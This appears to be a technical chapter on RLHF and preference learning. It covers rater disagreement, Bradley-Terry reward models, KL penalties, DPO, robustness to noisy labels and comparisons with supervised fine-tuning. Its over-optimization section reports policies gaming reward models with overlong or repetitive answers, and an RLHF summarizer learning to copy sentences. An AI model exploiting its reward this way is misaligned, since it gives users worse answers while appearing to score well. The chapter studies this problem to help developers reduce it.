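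Models' rankings depended on who was judging. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings of the top ten models. Rankings also depended on the subject. One small open model did well in conversations about controversies but poorly when people could talk about anything. Differences in questions don't explain all the disagreement, though, because people who asked nearly the same question still preferred different answers.

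The researchers also simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. They drew 100 raters, found the model with the highest average score and checked how other people had rated it. In the American sample, the population tended to get a worse model when only men chose than when a representative group did. When only white participants chose, the results were slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for participants who weren't white, a loss the overall average would have hidden. A representative sample reduces such problems but can't satisfy everybody. Even the most popular model was the first choice only 45% of the time when people saw it alongside up to three others.

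*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which is much larger. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, about two thirds of them in languages other than English. The team also surveyed 15,000 people in these countries. Participants chose among answers that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or individual freedom, and opinions varied widely within every country.

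The 21 language models they tested showed far less variety. Their answers in English matched the values of only 41% of people. Four answers sampled from the same model usually included none that expressed traditional values, so raters who held those values had no way to show it. A developer could see high agreement and wrongly conclude that people share the same values. This may also help explain why length and format are so prominent in Zhang and colleagues' list, because when answers express similar values, much of what raters can still disagree about is style.

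Meta addressed this by asking one model for four answers "that represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets containing an answer with traditional values from 15% to 60%. Several standard training methods had barely moved a model toward a chosen set of values when they used ordinary samples, but with the more varied answers, the fine-tuned models typically beat the originals 70–90% of the time. A GPT-4o judge labeled the training data and scored the results, so the experiments show what a model could learn from the answers but not how reliably people would have labeled them.

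### How an average can misrepresent everyone

Recruiting varied raters helps little if training reduces their opinions to one number. Suppose three people each score a brief answer and a detailed one from 1 to 10.

| Rater | Brief answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 |
| Chloe | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |

Length matters a great deal to all three raters, but the averages make it look irrelevant, and nobody gave either answer a 6. If the raters compare the answers instead, Ben and Chloe outvote Ana, and a majority label records only that the detailed answer won. A policy trained on many such labels will write detailed answers for everyone, including Ana, who would score them 2.

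Keeping all three labels is better because the reward model can learn that raters choose detailed answers two times in three. But it would learn the same thing from three people with no firm opinion who each pick the detailed answer two thirds of the time. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models can treat divided opinion much like agreement on a winner. They trained reward models based on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores, combined across raters for each answer. Its predictions for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When raters strongly preferred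 different answers, the average gap was 1.34, closer to a clear win than to a tie. Training on every rater's label instead of a combined one did not solve the problem.

Language models acting as judges behaved similarly. One chose a winner for 74% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed. Such a judge can penalize a reasonable way of handling disagreement. In six ambiguous cases from another benchmark, one model asked the user for clarification, and the judge marked that response as the loser in five of them.

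A reward model can also predict how widely opinions vary. In the version that Zhang and colleagues propose, the reward for each answer is a bell curve with a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures the spread. The difference between the rewards for answers A and B is then a bell curve too:

mean difference = μ_A − μ_B

variance of the difference = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation, ρ, is higher when more raters call the pair a tie. The researchers treat a score difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. The model can then predict what share of raters will give each label, and training moves these predictions toward the actual shares. If the mean difference is zero and its standard deviation is 4, the model predicts that about 35% of raters will strongly prefer A and about 35% will strongly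 prefer B. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it predicts that 68% will call a tie. An ordinary reward model would give A and B equal scores in both cases.

This method predicted raters' choices about as accurately as the usual one, at 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. It was somewhat better at detecting contested pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, while ordinary reward models scored slightly below chance. A variant that predicts how many raters will give each of the five scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

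These modest gains could help a developer decide which prompts need more labels, or when the policy should ask users what they want. But the developer can't tell from the predicted spread why raters disagree, because careless raters widen it just as people with different values do. Nor can the developer tell which users would side with Ana. To separate carelessness from a difference in values, the developer needs more information from the raters.

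### Finding out why raters disagree

The most useful check is to show raters some items twice, which lets us compare disagreement between people with inconsistency within one person. Suppose two raters agree 70% of the time. If each repeats their choices only 70% of the time, there is little sign of lasting differences between them. If each repeats 95% of their choices, they probably hold different opinions or understand the question differently.

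Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. A gap of several days is better, since people who remember their first choice will look more consistent than they are. In a project with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, 500 repeats would add $250. The researchers consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough to estimate individual consistency. But if a rater makes the same choice 70% of the time, 20 repeats leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, which is too wide to rank individual raters. Forty raters with 20 repeats each would give a margin of about three points for the group.

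A project can test for position bias by showing half the repeated pairs in their original order and half reversed. If raters change their minds much more often on the reversed pairs, position is influencing their choices. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that people's ratings of how similar two answers seemed remained stable after a long delay and with the order reversed. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality, so a preference project should run its own check.

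Researchers can randomly assign raters to one of two wordings of a question, such as "Which answer is more helpful?" and "Which answer assists the user more effectively?" If the results differ, the wording is affecting the labels. The two versions must mean the same thing. Asking whether an answer is "accurate and complete" instead of "accurate" adds a second standard, so a change in the results would not be surprising.

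"No preference" and "cannot judge" should be separate choices, because a rater may find two answers equally good or may be unable to evaluate them. If many raters choose "no preference", the answers are probably too similar to teach the model much. If many choose "cannot judge", the prompt may be ambiguous or require expertise.

Asking raters to explain their choices can reveal that two people imagined different users, or that one valued caution and the other directness. Community Alignment's raters explained 44% of their choices. Explanations are less reliable as proof that a rater had a good reason at the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly displayed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and one praised the accuracy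 of an answer they had just rejected.

The page showed only one answer, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether the original choices were sound. It does show that people can write a convincing explanation for a choice they never made. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping both answers on the screen and asking raters to state what matters to them before they choose. Reasons that recur across many of a rater's choices are better evidence of a real preference than a single explanation.

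## Turning comparisons into a trained model

Developers assume a simple formula for how raters choose, which lets them turn raters' choices into the scores that reinforcement learning uses. The same formula shows how wrong labels distort training.

### From choices to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score, r, and assumes that a rater picks answer A over answer B with this probability:

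P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) leaves only the gap between the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula can also be solved for the gap. If raters choose A 90% of the time, the gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20.

Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The model also assumes that preferences are consistent. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and A should beat C about 88% of the time. No set of scores can fit raters who usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

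### Training the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a probability for each token. Training adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the reward model assigns the rater's choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if the rejected answer scores 1 point higher. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability that the reward model assigned to the rejected answer, which is 27%, 50% and 73% in these three cases. Comparisons that the reward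 model predicts badly therefore have the most influence, which is harmful if the label is wrong.

The loss extends easily to a choice of the best of four answers, the format that Ziegler and colleagues used:

loss = −log [e^(r_best) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))]

Suppose four answers have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The first answer has a 61% chance of winning, and if the rater picks it, the loss is 0.49. For a full ranking, the Plackett-Luce model treats the rater as picking the best answer, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. Each of the two orders consistent with these scores has a 61% × 58% × 50% chance, or about 18%. Ouyang and colleagues instead split each ranking into pairs and averaged the pairwise losses.

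### Reward minus a penalty

If the policy trained on the reward model's scores alone, it could drift into strange text that happened to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt, training tries to maximize the average, over the policy's answers, of

r(answer) − β × log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)]

Here π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer is ten times as probable under the policy as under the starting model, the logarithm is 2.30, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, measured in nats, so developers call the whole term a KL penalty.

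According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text that the reward model scores reliably. In their style tasks, raters judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, so the team also relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. For these tasks they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance from the starting model, 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text.

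We can work out the best possible policy from the objective. If one answer had a higher penalized reward than another, the policy could improve by moving a little probability to it. At the optimum, then, the penalized reward must be the same constant, c, for every answer to a prompt:

r(answer) − β × log [π*(answer) / π_ref(answer)] = c

Solving for the optimal policy, π*, gives

π*(answer) = π_ref(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β) / Z

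where Z = e^(c/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy keeps the starting model's preferences but multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the starting model gives answer A a 20% chance and B an 80% chance, and A scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the optimal policy chooses A 40% of the time. With β = 0.5 it chooses A 65% of the time, and with β = 0.1 almost always.

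Developers can't compute this policy directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Ziegler's continuations were 24 tokens long with a vocabulary of 50,257, so about 10^113 continuations were possible. RLHF instead approaches the optimum by trial and error, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps.

### How DPO avoids the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the trial and error. They rearranged the equation for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy:

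r(answer) = β × log [π*(answer) / π_ref(answer)] + c

The constant c is unknown, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we take the gap between them. Putting this gap into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log logistic(β × log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β × log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Everything in this formula is a probability that the two language models can calculate for a given text. The developer can therefore train on stored comparisons, much as in SFT, without sampling new answers.

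The table shows one update, with β = 0.1, for a pair that the policy ranks in the wrong order. Log-probabilities of whole answers are large negative numbers because each is a sum over many tokens.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the starting model | −50 | −48 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −52 | −45 |
| Difference | −2 | +3 |
| Implied reward (difference × β) | −0.2 | +0.3 |
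| Direction of the update | +0.062 | −0.062 |
| Log-probability after a step of size 10 | −51.38 | −45.62 |

The implied gap is −0.5, so the policy in effect gives the rater's choice a 38% chance. The update is β times the remaining 62%, or 0.062, up for the chosen answer and down for the rejected one. After the step, the gap narrows to −0.38 and the loss falls from 0.97 to 0.90.

The calculation treats the two log-probabilities as independent. In a real model they depend on the same parameters, so a step can move both in the same direction. DPO's loss falls even if both log-probabilities fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls further. Rafailov and colleagues also found that without the weighting by how wrong the policy is (62% here), the model's text could degenerate.

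In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. The two methods share an objective, but experiments by Swamy and colleagues showed that they don't always give the same result.

### What flipped labels do to the scores

Suppose raters would choose A over B 90% of the time, but a random 20% of all labels come out reversed. A now wins whenever a choice of A survives or a choice of B gets flipped:

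0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A reward model trained on these labels will learn a gap of log(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05, instead of 2.20.

| True preference for A | True score gap | Preference with 20% flipped | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

The better answer still wins in every row, so with enough data the reward model will rank the answers correctly. But flipped labels shrink strong preferences the most. When a fifth of the labels are flipped, even a unanimous preference shows up as only 80%, so a dangerous answer that nearly everyone would reject scores only slightly lower than one that 90% would reject.

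Smaller gaps also make the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. With β = 1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the better answer by 9 if the labels were clean, but only by 2.8 with the flips. A developer can partly make up for this by lowering β.

### Random errors and shared errors

Randomly flipped labels mostly waste data. In 100 labels with a 20% flip rate, the 20 wrong labels cancel 20 of the right ones, leaving a net signal of 60. The random scatter doesn't shrink with the signal, and it falls only with the square root of the number of labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, a version of DPO corrected for a known flip rate ε needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. This is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times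 at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

The reward model learns any bias that raters share. Suppose a long answer is 0.5 points worse than a short one, but its length makes every rater see it as 1 point better than it is. The long answer then appears 0.5 points better than the short one, so raters choose it 62% of the time and the reward model learns to score it higher, however many labels there are.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compared random and systematic labelling errors in simulations where the true preference was a known direction in feature space. With correct labels, the learned direction was off by about 9 degrees. When 10–40% of the labels were flipped at random, the error for ordinary DPO averaged about 22 degrees. It rose to 34 degrees when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Correcting for the overall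 flip rate made the estimated strength of the preferences more accurate but left the errors in direction at 22 and 34 degrees.

### How noise affects trained models

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much noise DPO can tolerate. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on summaries and dialogue, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. They used the reward model to produce the correct labels, which they then corrupted, and to compare the trained policy with the SFT model.

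When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model beat the SFT model more than half the time. Training on completely random labels made the model worse.

Real data probably falls in the less harmful part of this range. The paper puts noise in preference data at 20–40%, but its figure of 19–37% for human raters appears to be the disagreement rate in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Raters are wrong less often than they disagree. In the independent-error model, a 28% disagreement rate corresponds to 17% wrong labels.

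A stronger KL penalty didn't protect the models from noise and sometimes made them worse. Filtering out close pairs helped when errors were concentrated in those pairs, even though the best filter removed more than half the data. Filtering didn't help when labels were flipped uniformly at random. The filtering results are optimistic because the researchers identified close pairs with the same reward model that defined the right answers, whereas a developer would have only an estimate of that model.

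#### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Other researchers have changed the loss instead of the data. Conservative DPO mixes in a small amount of the loss for the opposite label to keep the policy's preference for either response from becoming too strong. But this further weakens preferences that the flips have already weakened. In the example above, giving the opposite label 20% of the weight would move the apparent preference from 74% to 64%, further from the true 90%.

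The robust DPO of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues subtracts the opposite loss:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, this restores the 74% to exactly 90% on average. The researchers flipped 40% of the labels in a task of writing positive movie reviews. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO's average score for positive sentiment was 0.88, while robust DPO and DPO on clean labels both scored 0.99. The task was fairly easy because the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment.

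*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss that amounts to the likelihood of the observed label, assuming a certain share of labels are flipped. When the model strongly contradicts a label, that label has little effect on training. At a gap of −5, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.99 under the ordinary loss but only 0.02 under the new loss with an assumed flip rate of 20%.

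They tested the new loss on a three-billion-parameter Llama model and an existing set of dialogue comparisons, with GPT-5 as the judge. Ordinary DPO's win rate against the SFT model fell from 85% to 80% when they flipped an extra 20% of the labels, and to 70% when they flipped an extra 40%. With the new loss, the win rates were 91%, 90% and 86%. Reward models declined at a similar rate. When the team used an ordinary reward model to pick the best of 20 answers, its win rate fell from 80% to 78% and then 70%.

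Luo and colleagues give each comparison its own weight and adjust it during training. At a weight of 1, training uses the label as given; at 0.5 it ignores the label, and at 0 it reverses it. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons, then used a reward model to compare each policy with one trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. A score above 50% means the policy did better than that baseline.

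| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO, which treats each pair as correct, flipped or tied | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| One weight per comparison | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The last two methods and the loss from Wang, Liu and colleagues also beat ordinary DPO when nobody had flipped any labels. The original datasets may have contained errors, or these methods may help in another way, such as by keeping the policy from fitting unusual pairs too closely. Finding the flipped labels is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Luo's method detected only about 30% of them, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct.

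Having only one label per comparison limits how well any such method can detect flipped labels. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even someone who knew that the true gap between the two answers was 2.20 would be wrong 10% of the time about whether it was flipped, because raters choose the weaker answer that often without any flip.

Most of these experiments used random flips, which are the easiest kind to correct. *When Human Preferences Flip* made the chance of a flip depend on the item.

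That 2025 paper reports that ordinary DPO deteriorated quickly, while several robust losses, including robust DPO, held up moderately well. None of these losses can correct a preference that all the raters share, because they treat the majority's choice as the truth.

### How many comparisons are enough

The number of rater choices needed depends on how hard the raters' standard is to learn. For cheerful or descriptive prose, Ziegler and colleagues got about the same results from 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 choices. For summaries, raters preferred the model trained on 60,000 choices to the one trained on 30,000 for 62% of news articles but only 40% of Reddit posts. Results varied between training runs, so comparing a single pair of runs gives only weak evidence about the value of more data.

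*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models of every size tested were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data helped all of them, and larger reward models usually improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't.

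More recent work suggests that adding comparisons brings steadily diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human raters. They used each trained model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest quality they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons improves quality slightly less than going from 3,000 to 30,000, although it takes ten times as many new labels. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels were flipped.

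Their explanation is that training on comparisons resembles picking the best of many random draws. Comparisons can identify good answers only among those compared, and the best of a larger set of draws is usually only a little better. The experiment added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts, and the curve might be different with one comparison per prompt.

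### Old answers or new ones

Ziegler and colleagues compared online collection, in which raters keep judging new answers as the policy changes, with offline collection, in which they judge only the starting model's answers. Online collection helped only for summaries. When each model was trained on 60,000 choices, raters preferred the online model's summaries 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The researchers warn that chance differences between runs could account for much of the advantage on news articles, at least on automatic measures.

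A plausible reason for the difference is that making text cheerful takes only a small change, so the starting model's answers still resemble the trained policy's. Learning to summarize changes the answers more, and a reward model that was not trained on the new answers may score them inaccurately.

Online collection is also hard to run. In Ziegler's system, the raters, reward model and policy all had to work at the same time, so a fault in any part could stop everything. Collecting in batches, as Stiennon and colleagues did, avoids most of this because the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains.

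DPO often uses stored comparisons of answers from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first using SFT on the preferred answers to bring the starting model closer to the one that wrote them.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some of these answers are good, but the reward model overrates others. Past a certain point, further training can raise the score while making the answers worse, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking.

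To measure reward model overoptimization, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labeled by the large one, optimized policies against the smaller models, and scored those policies with the large model. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

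They describe the distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence. When a developer simply picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the true gain follows the curve

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5. The researchers fitted the curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve is d × (a − b × log d), which declines more slowly.

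Ordinary noise in the scores makes the gain smaller than expected, but can't by itself make answers worse. If noise accounts for half the variation in scores, an answer that scores 2 points above average will on average be only 1 point better. The decline probably comes from the reward model's errors on answers unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The OpenAI researchers had seen policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also lists repetition and exaggerated style among the usual signs of this problem.

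DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. Adding a correction for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

The most common remedy is to limit how far the policy moves. In the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving too far but didn't make it any better at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Aouad and colleagues propose letting the limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. A limit that suits one method may not suit another, because for a similar improvement,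 reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of n answers.

Larger reward models and more comparisons delay the decline. New labels on the policy's latest answers also delay it by correcting the reward model where the policy is now exploiting it. Under simplified assumptions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds a gain proportional to log k, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. Developers can also train several reward models and lower the reward for answers that the models score differently. This reduces over-optimization but doesn't eliminate it, since the models can all make the same mistakes.

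The reward score can't show when the decline has begun, because it keeps rising. A developer can save copies of the policy at several distances from the starting model, have people compare the copies' answers, and keep the copy they prefer.

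## Testing whether the result beats supervised training

Having people compare saved copies of a policy helps a developer choose which copy to keep, but it doesn't show whether the money spent on comparisons would have been better spent on demonstrations. The best-known evidence that models trained on comparisons beat models trained by supervised fine-tuning comes from three OpenAI studies from 2019 to 2022. The win rates are high, but only the 2019 study trained a summarizer on comparisons without first training it on demonstrations.

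### What a fair test needs

Both methods should start from the same pretrained model, and the supervised demonstrations should be good. A developer who compares an RLHF model with an untuned model learns only that fine-tuning helped. If the demonstrations came free from a website, a win over SFT may only show that the website's text was poor.

Both methods should also use the same amount of rater time and, ideally, computing. Matching the number of examples isn't enough when a demonstration takes longer to produce than a comparison.

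The raters who judge the final answers shouldn't be the people whose choices trained the model, because RLHF rewards a model for exploiting those raters' habits. New raters from the same supplier help, although they may have the same habits.

Length needs a separate check because raters often prefer longer answers, and a model can learn to write longer answers that aren't better. A developer can hold all answers to a similar length, or estimate how often each model would win if the lengths were equal. The estimate can overcorrect, since some answers are longer because they include something the user needed.

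Finally, the test needs a measure other than preference, such as whether the source supports every statement in a summary. That measure shouldn't favor one method by design. ROUGE, for example, favors SFT because it scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written reference, and SFT trains a model to imitate such references.

### Cheerful and descriptive prose

Ziegler and colleagues had three raters judge continuations of each of 1,024 book excerpts for their two style tasks. The model trained on 5,000 choices beat the starting model on 88% of excerpts for cheerful text and 86% for vivid description. In one excerpt, three people approach the counter of a police station. The starting model continued with routine greetings, while the fine-tuned model had the constable smile and wave them in, "his eyes twinkling".

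This is a large effect for so little data, but the starting model had no training in either style. The model closest to a supervised baseline learned from a classifier of positive and negative Amazon reviews. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices for 77% of excerpts. That result shows that judgements about the actual task were more useful than labels borrowed from another one. It doesn't compare choices with demonstrations, because nobody wrote cheerful continuations for a model to imitate.

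### The summarizer that learned to copy

For summaries, Ziegler's team trained an SFT model on the reference summaries in each dataset. They trained the main RLHF model without those references, starting from pretrained GPT-2 and using 60,000 choices by raters. Raters then compared summaries of 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles, with a majority of three deciding each winner.

| Which summary won | Reddit posts | News articles |
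|---|---|---|
| RLHF model over untuned model | 96% | 91% |
| RLHF model over SFT model | 97% | 80% |
| RLHF model over SFT followed by RLHF | 80% | 74% |
| RLHF model over human-written reference | 96% | 84% |
| RLHF model over the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| First three sentences over SFT model | 97% | 89% |

The RLHF model had a 97% win rate over SFT on Reddit posts, but the first three sentences of the post did equally well. On news articles, the first three sentences beat SFT more often than the RLHF model did. A developer could have satisfied these raters without any training by copying the first three sentences of each text.

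The RLHF model had learned to do much the same thing, copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. For a story about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, it copied two sentences about the weather and the length of the delay. The human-written summary also mentioned the purpose of the flight, which was to prove the power of renewable energy.

The model copied selectively. Its summaries of news articles began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". On Reddit, the rate fell from 28% to 0.2% for posts that began with a greeting or a filler word such as "so". Ziegler and colleagues call such models "smart copiers", but they don't attribute this selectivity to the reward model, because the untuned model also skipped these openings.

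Copying also kept the summaries truthful. The researchers read 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted those that contained only statements the source supported.

| Model | Accurate on Reddit | Accurate on news |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| SFT followed by RLHF | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| RLHF only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The counts for the copying model work out to 87% and 97%, although the paper's text gives 90% and 95%. The SFT models paraphrased more, but badly, often swapping names or joining parts of different sentences into false statements. Raters had good reason to prefer an accurate copy to a garbled paraphrase, so part of the win over SFT was a real improvement in accuracy.

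Starting RLHF from the SFT model reduced copying to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news, and the resulting model had the best ROUGE scores of those the researchers trained. The copying model, which raters overwhelmingly preferred, had lower ROUGE scores than the SFT model. Neither ROUGE nor rater preference identifies accurate summaries in the model's own words, which is what the researchers wanted.

The researchers offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that the untuned model sometimes copied accurately and raters, who had not been told to penalize copying, rewarded it, so training made it more common. This accounts for the wins over other models, but it doesn't explain why raters also rejected the human-written summaries. The second explanation, that some raters checked for copying as a shortcut, fits both results.

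Stiennon and colleagues later found flaws in the news dataset's reference summaries, which partly excuse the raters' choices on news articles. The raters' choices on Reddit posts are harder to excuse. Ziegler's raters preferred a post's first three sentences to its author's own summary 97% of the time, whereas simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts with Stiennon's more closely supervised raters. Stiennon's team had filtered out weak posts and summaries, so the two tests aren't identical, but the reversal suggests that the raters' standards strongly influenced the earlier result.

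### A small model against one ten times larger

Stiennon's team had raters compare each model's summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries the posters had written. Raters preferred the summary from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time. They preferred the summary from an SFT model about ten times larger only 43% of the time, and the summary from a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model about 70% of the time.

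These percentages measure wins against the references, so we have to estimate how often the small RLHF model would beat the large SFT model directly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula used in reward models, a 61% win rate corresponds to a score 0.45 above the references, and 43% to a score 0.28 below them. The gap of 0.73 implies that the RLHF model would win about 67% of direct comparisons.

The SFT baselines were reasonably strong. All models generated text at a temperature of zero, which worked best in the team's tests. The team also checked its supervised method on news articles, where the model slightly beat the best published ROUGE scores of mid-2019. The baselines' main weakness was their training data, the free summaries written by Reddit users.

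Length explains some of the advantage. The researchers had limited summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens, but the RLHF models wrote near the upper limit. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted raters' choices from the models being compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal. The RLHF models' win rates against the references fell by about five percentage points, which left the 6.7-billion-parameter model at roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that model's lead over an SFT model of the same size.

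The reward model favored longer summaries more than the raters did. When someone improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained with such a reward model will write somewhat longer summaries than its raters wanted.

Raters also scored each summary from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF model scored higher than SFT on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. It received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for SFT at the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries. These scores are more informative than a simple preference, but they came from the project's own raters. The best check on those raters was a comparison with researchers, who judged some of the same pairs and agreed with them 73% of the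 time, as often as the raters agreed with one another.

The team then gave the models news articles without any further training.

| Summaries of news articles | Average quality (1–7) | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
| Pretrained model shown examples | 4.60 | 142 |
| RLHF on Reddit | 5.25 | 175 |
| SFT on news | 5.40 | 300 |
| Human-written reference | 5.54 | 314 |
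| First three sentences | 6.23 | 475 |

All the models in the table had 6.7 billion parameters. SFT on Reddit posts left the model no better at summarizing news than the pretrained model, while RLHF on Reddit posts brought it close to a model trained on news summaries. This suggests that the model learned something about summaries in general from raters' choices, and that the demonstrations mostly showed it how Reddit users write them. Even so, nothing in the table beat copying an article's first three sentences, partly because this copied text was longer than the other summaries and so covered more of the article.

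### InstructGPT against GPT-3 and against SFT

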